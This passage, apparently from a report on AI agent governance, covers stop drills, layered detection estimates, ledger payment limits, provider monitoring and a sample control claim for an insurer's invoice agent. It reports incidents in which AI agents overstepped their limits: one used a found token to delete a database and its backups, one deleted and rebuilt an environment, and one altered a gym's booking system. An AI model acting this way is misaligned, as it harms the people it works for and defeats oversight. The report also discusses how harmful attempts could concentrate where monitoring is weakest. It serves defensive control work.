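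The insurer can't count on a law to speed up such warnings. The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, including one to consider compulsory reporting within a time limit. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations don't yet create a reporting rule.

### A stop drill

A written plan is weak evidence that staff can stop an agent. In a 2024 audit report, ANAO recorded that 82% of the Australian government entities it covered rated themselves as having an incident response plan. The same audit examined Services Australia and the financial crime agency AUSTRAC closely and found their arrangements for managing incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The Five Eyes cyber security agencies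 advise testing response plans and training teams before an incident, with an emphasis on rapid containment, according to Cyber Daily's summary.

The insurer can do this with a stop drill. An engineer makes the invoice agent's connector enter a marked penny payment, like those in the logging test, but in a form that the monitor should flag. The reviewers don't know about the drill, but one director does and can call it off if real payments are at risk. Everyone involved then responds as they would to a real incident, including cutting off the agent's access.

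During a drill, someone records the time of each step. The last step needs care because an administrator who has clicked "disable" will believe the job is done. The engineer should therefore keep trying a harmless action by every route the agent could use, and record the time of the last attempt that succeeds.

| Step | First drill | After two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment entered until alert appears | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
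| Alert appears until someone opens it | 90 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Someone opens it until they judge it real | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| They judge it real until someone authorises the stop | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Stop authorised until the last attempt succeeds | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total | 195 minutes | 70 minutes |

The payment file leaves at 6 p.m., so with a total of 195 minutes, staff can stop only payments entered before 2.45 p.m. If the agent enters payments evenly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., about a third are entered too late to stop. The share caught in time is then about 54%, compared with the monitor's overall catch rate of 80%.

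The two changes are to send payment alerts straight to accounts payable and to let the duty manager stop the agent without asking a director. Together they move the limit to 4.50 p.m. and raise the share caught in time to about 71%. A much better monitor, with a catch rate of 95%, would raise that share to only 64% if the insurer kept its original procedures. Alternatively, the insurer could keep them and move the cut-off for the day's file to 2.45 p.m., which would delay about a third of payments by a day.

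The drill should also record which other programs stopped, how long staff took to restart them, and whether they could reverse the penny payment. Separately, the insurer can ask a friendly garage to report a suspicious payment to its public inbox on a Friday afternoon, and time how long the message takes to reach the duty manager. It can also ask each supplier to confirm who would cancel an API key at night.

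A single drill on a quiet Tuesday underestimates how long a response can take, so the insurer should repeat it at month-end and when the usual mainframe administrator is on holiday. If four drills take 40, 55, 70 and 190 minutes, the insurer should base its payment deadline on the slowest drill rather than the 89-minute average.

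## Deciding which protections to rely on

To decide whether the invoice agent should keep running, a director needs to see the results of the separate checks together and know which protections would still work if the combined result is poor.

### One estimate from four rates

Monitoring prevents harm only if four steps succeed in order. Each step's success rate is measured only on cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying the four rates gives the overall success rate. All the rates here are illustrative.

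| Step | In the test | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is known | 1 | 0.8 |
| Its action is logged | 1 | 0.7 |
| The action is flagged and reviewed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Staff stop it in time | 1 | 0.5 |
| All four | 60% | 17% |

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168

The monitor and reviewers that stopped six in ten harmful actions in the test would stop about one in six at the insurer. The 0.7 rate is close to the result of the marked-action test, and the 0.6 rate already allows for alerts lost among false alarms. Three of the seven conditions (traceable actions, known exits and a realistic test) have no rate of their own. If one of them fails, some of the four rates are too high.

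The result is also uncertain. If each rate could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

The calculation is more useful for choosing what to fix. Raising log coverage from 0.7 to 0.95 brings the total to 23%, and raising the share stopped in time from 0.5 to 0.9 brings it to 30%. A monitor and reviewers that never missed anything, which no company can get, would bring it only to 28%. Stopping has the most room for improvement because its rate is the lowest, and the stop drill showed that changes in procedure can raise that rate without a better monitor.

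### Why the average misleads

Suppose half of the harmful actions would happen in the insurer's modern systems and half in the mainframe and the programs around it.

| Step | Modern half | Old half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is known | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Its action is logged | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| The action is flagged and reviewed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Staff stop it in time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
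| All four | 51% | under 2% | 17% |

The averages are the same as before, but 17% is wrong for each half of the insurer and for the insurer as a whole, whose true rate is about 26%, midway between the rates for the two halves. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because good rates tend to occur together. An action in the cloud application is likely to be both well logged and easy to stop.

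The 26% figure is correct but may be more dangerous, because almost all the attempts the insurer stops are on systems where mistakes are easier to undo. An agent intent on harm would have no reason to divide its attempts evenly between the old and newer systems. If it aimed nine in ten at the old half, the insurer would stop fewer than 7% of all its attempts.

Repairing the old half helps, but slowly. Raising its stopping rate to 0.9 would increase the share of harmful actions prevented there from under 2% to about 15%, and raising its log coverage to 0.95 as well would increase it to 31%. Together, these repairs could take a year, and more than two-thirds of harmful actions there would still succeed.

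### Protections in the system of record

Some protections don't depend on this sequence. For example, the ledger can reject a payment even if the insurer doesn't know about the agent that requested it.

| Protection | Must the insurer know the agent? | Must the action be logged? | Must a person react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and reviewers | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the deadline |
| Cancelling the agent's access | Yes | Usually, or nobody knows to do it | Yes, before the deadline |
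| Read-only access | No | No | No |
| Payment limits | No | No | No |
| Two-person approval | No | No | Yes, but the payment waits |
| Tested backups | No | Only to find what changed | Yes, before the backup expires |

The last four are also old ideas, though all of them can still fail. Many ledgers already support limits and second approvals because their owners needed protection from clerks' mistakes and fraud long before AI agents existed.

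An account with read-only access can look at records but not change them. This doesn't stop an agent from sending what it reads to the wrong person, and the restriction applies only to that account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes an incident in April 2026 at Railway, a company that hosts applications. A customer's coding agent found a Railway access token stored on the user's computer and used it to delete the customer's production database, as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway offers tokens that work for a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account.

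The insurer has the same weakness, since the password to the ledger is stored in the connector's settings file. Giving the agent a read-only account achieves little if the agent can open that file. An engineer should search every machine the agent can reach for passwords and tokens that grant more access than the agent is meant to have.

Payment limits hold even when everyone involved makes a mistake. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the entry. Citigroup told Lake (2025) that a payment of that size could not have gone through and that other controls would have kept the money inside the bank. No money left the bank, although this description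 of the controls is Citigroup's own.

A limit that blocks only absurd amounts is not much use, though. Lake also recalls that in 2020 Citigroup meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but wired them $900 million, more than 100 times the intended amount.

The insurer should therefore cap its total daily payments somewhat above what it spends on an ordinary day. If the ledger requires a second approval only for payments above £10,000, an agent making 1,200 payments a day could still send almost £12 million without one. If the average invoice is £1,500, ordinary payments total £1.8 million a day, and a daily cap of £2.5 million would leave room for busy days while blocking most of the excess. The ledger's limits don't apply to files the connector writes to the transfer folder, because the transfer program sends whatever is there, so the insurer should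 ask its bank to enforce the daily cap too.

Two-person approval can fail because the second person doesn't check properly, as at Citigroup, or because the rule doesn't apply to the agent, as seems to have happened at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and Amazon's usual requirement for a second approval did not apply.

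Amazon rejects much of this. It blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool. It also says the disruption was limited to one service in one region. Both accounts agree that the permissions were too broad and that Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only afterwards, which matters more to the insurer than the dispute. Before relying on a mandatory review rule, the insurer should try sending a payment with only one approval through every route into the ledger.

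People also tire of approving things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had therefore switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work for code, which a developer can restore, but it works badly for payments, because the money may be gone by the time somebody steps in.

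Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load, and slowing the agent down or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds the cap. At two minutes each, 1,200 approvals a day would take 40 hours. If the insurer required approval only for large payments and for bank accounts it hasn't paid before, perhaps 60 a day, reviewing them would take two hours and reviewers might keep reading the requests.

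Handing the second approval to another AI agent saves time but weakens the check, because models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a person to approve as well when the stakes are high.

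Backups fail when the agent can delete them too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that in the Railway incident, the customer, a startup called PocketOS, said its backups were on the same storage volume as its live data and that one request deleted both. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. But PocketOS could not have counted on that recovery while it was rebuilding its records by hand.

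The agent in the incident also used an old route into a newer system. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API. The interface that an agent uses may lack a safeguard that exists in the one staff use, so the insurer has to test both.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 harmful acts in the old half would break one of the ledger's rules, and that the rules hold 95% of the time. The rules would then stop about 67 of the 100, while monitoring would stop fewer than two. Most of the remaining acts would look like ordinary business, such as a slightly inflated payment to a real garage. Each would still cost the insurer money, but less than the blocked acts would have, and the insurer would know whom to ask for a refund.

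### Whether the AI provider can monitor instead

An insurer with poor logs might reasonably hope to leave the monitoring to the company that supplies the model. The provider receives a request at every step, even from an agent the IT department doesn't know about, and its records don't depend on the mainframe. It also sees the agents of thousands of customers, so it may recognise a pattern that is new to the insurer. It can halt an agent by refusing its next request. If all this worked, the first two rates in the estimate would rise to nearly 1.

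*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It explains that what a provider can see depends on where the agent runs.

| Where the agent runs | Who holds the records |
|---|---|
| In the company's own cloud account, using a provider's model | The provider has the requests, unless the customer has turned logging off; the company has the actions |
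| Inside a supplier's product | The supplier, which gives its customers a filtered view |
| On a company computer, using a provider's model | The provider has the requests; the computer has the actions |
| On the company's own hardware, with a downloaded model | Only the company, if it keeps any |

A company that hosts its own model therefore gets no protection from provider monitoring. It may still have good reasons to self-host, such as keeping medical details out of other companies' hands.

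Even when a provider receives the requests, it may not keep them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that eligible customers can have their prompts and the model's responses discarded once a request is complete. Safety checks still run, but they examine each interaction separately, and OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may show up only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system meant to find such patterns while sending it only a narrow safety signal.

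Anthropic first took the opposite approach and began keeping all traffic for 30 days with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models for internal business applications, while it introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in a cloud account the customer controls.

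Who watches the agent also depends on whether the insurer buys the model through a reseller. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting other companies' models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models. In April 2026, AWS also described an arrangement in which the companies that made the models had no access to customers' prompts. The insurer can't tell who is watching its agent from the model's name, so it has to read the contract for that model and purchasing route.

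Even a provider that keeps everything it receives sees only part of what happens. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were carried out. At the insurer, the change to a supplier's bank details on Friday and the payment on Monday might look like two unrelated requests, and the provider would never see what the connector wrote to the ledger.

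Using several providers splits the record further. If the clerks' tidying agent uses one provider's model and the invoice agent uses another's, the first provider might see a bank account number change without knowing that a payment depends on it, while the second would see only the altered invoice.

Missing business context is probably the hardest gap to close. AWS concedes that the safety mechanisms built into models can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need, such as that of police analysts who read threats as part of their job. The insurer has the same problem with a payment to a garage's new bank account, because the provider can't phone the garage to check that the change is genuine.

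Timing is also a problem, because the insurer's payment file leaves at six and detection may come later. Amazon describes its retained traffic as material for automated offline detection, which happens after the event. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare incident, even with all its own records.

Forrester concludes that companies still need their own security for anything they want to detect or prevent. Provider monitoring is still worth having as an extra layer. If it independently stopped even one harmful action in ten, the total share stopped at the insurer would rise from 17% to about 25%. But the insurer has no measured rate for provider monitoring, so it shouldn't include one in a control guarantee. The insurer can ask the provider what data it keeps, whether it links requests together, and whom it would call at the insurer if it found something.

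### The six agencies' guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance that starts with an earlier question, whether an organisation is ready to use an agent at all. An appendix lists the cyber security measures the organisation should have in place first. Before making any repairs, the insurer would have most of them in place in one system and few in the other.

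| Prerequisite | Cloud application | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication | The agent has its own identity | A shared account name and password |
| Access limited to the exact resources, operations and times needed | Close to this | 31 kinds of transaction, at any hour |
| Credentials that expire when the job is done | One-hour tokens | A fixed password |
| Extra rights for a sub-task, removed when it ends | Possible with separate tokens | The same rights throughout a session |
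| A sandbox with encryption, rate limits and cleaned inputs | In place | An exit that nobody documented |
| Checks that messages are intact and recent | In place | None in the connector |
| Components whose owner fully understands them, including what they may trigger | Mostly | Nobody can list every overnight job |
| Response plans and teams that the organisation tests regularly | A token takes a minute to cancel | No drill before the first one took 195 minutes |

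The appendix also calls for systems designed to make signs of deception visible, secure protocols and default settings, and recognised frameworks such as zero trust. During development, it calls for secure coding practices, checks on outside suppliers' components, governance policies, monitoring of components for unusual behaviour, and threat modelling (working out in advance who or what could cause harm and how). It has no easier standard for systems too old to comply.

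Most of the list is ordinary security advice. The insurer will struggle most with the requirement to understand every component fully, because no product supplies that understanding and the people who wrote the overnight jobs have retired.

Under the guidance, organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move on to riskier work by itself. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

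They also suggest looking for ways to avoid using an agent, including dropping low-value processes. The insurer could ask garages to enter their invoices in a web form with fixed fields. It would then no longer need the tidying agent, though some garages would complain.

The most sensible reading of this advice is that organisations should start with low-risk uses and need evidence before going further. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises the message as using agents only "where strictly necessary", which goes further than the guidance does. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sounded more encouraging, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as their assurance improves. The May guidance also includes gradual expansion, and it gives detailed advice on approving high-stakes actions, which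 would be unnecessary if agents were never to be used for them.

One objection is that this gives up much of what agents are for. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that the autonomy that makes agents useful also brings new risks, so removing the risks tends to make agents less useful. At the insurer, an agent saves time by doing the dull, repetitive work of paying invoices.

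Data on how agents are used now suggests that the loss would be smaller than it sounds. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. But nearly half the actions were software engineering, where changes are easy to undo, and a model made the classifications from partial information. For the insurer's agent, 1,200 of its 12,000 daily actions, or about 10%, are payments that become hard to reverse at six o'clock.

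How much time the insurer loses by being cautious depends mainly on how long a proper check takes. Suppose clerks take five minutes to process each invoice by hand, which adds up to 100 hours a day. Under a strict reading of the guidance, the agent could prepare each payment and a clerk could approve and enter it. If the clerk's part takes one minute, the insurer still saves 80 hours a day. If a proper check makes it three minutes, the insurer saves only 40, and the objection becomes much stronger.

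A compromise is to let the ledger release small payments to bank accounts already on file, and have clerks spend the full five minutes on each of the remaining 10% of payments. That takes ten hours a day and saves 90 hours. It goes beyond the strict reading, and the insurer could defend it only if the ledger actually enforces its limits.

The advice is also hard to apply because nobody can tell how risky a task is from its name. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its low-risk advice, this time to individuals, after news reports about an AI assistant that somebody had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. Booking a gym class sounds harmless, but the harm came from what the assistant was able to change. The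 insurer should therefore rate an agent's risk by its access. By that measure, "paying routine invoices" with an account that can also change bank details is a high-risk task.

### A written claim

By this point, the insurer should be able to state its claim specifically enough that someone could prove it wrong. "We monitor our agents and catch 80% of harmful actions" is too vague because it has no stated scope or expiry date.

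The sample claim below treats the two halves separately and gives a rate for the cloud application. It covers one named agent, so the first of the four rates is 1 by definition. Suppose tests put the other three at 95%, 60% and 90%, which gives the 51% calculated earlier. The lower ends of their margins of error are about 91%, 53% and 70%, which multiply to 34%, so the insurer claims a rate of one third. All three rates are unlikely to be that low at once, but being cautious is the insurer's only way to allow for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant in the tests.

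For the ledger, the claim relies on rules and gives no detection rate. A board that reads this is better placed than one that reads "80%", because it can see that the limits protect the money and can ask who is allowed to change them.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This claim covers the registered invoice agent, with the model version and settings used in the tests, in the claims application and the payment ledger. It does not cover other agents, or anybody else who uses this agent's logins. |
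| Claims application | For the kinds of harmful change listed in the test plan, staff will stop at least one in three before it affects a payment. |
| Payment ledger | Without a second person's approval, the ledger will refuse any payment by the agent that exceeds £10,000 or goes to a bank account not already on file. It will refuse every attempt by the agent to change bank details. The bank will reject a daily payment file above £2.5 million. The insurer claims no detection rate for wrong payments within these limits. |
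| Evidence | In the claims application, 190 of 200 marked actions reached the monitor in time, reviewers recognised 120 of 200 planted harmful acts, and staff met the deadline in 18 of 20 stop drills. Engineers attempted each forbidden ledger entry by every known route, and the ledger refused them all. The bank rejected an oversized test file. Staff restored the ledger from a backup that the agent cannot reach. |
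| Known gaps | The tests did not include the overnight jobs. The ledger keeps no record of lookups, so the agent's account has no access to customers' files. |
| Expiry | The claim ends 90 days after signature. It ends sooner if the model, the connector, the monitor's threshold, the agent's permissions or the ledger's limits change, if a daily marked action fails to arrive, or if a search finds another agent that can enter payments. |
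| Owner | The claims director signs the claim, answers for it and decides whether the agent restarts after a stop. When the claim ends, the agent loses its access to the ledger until the director signs a new one. |
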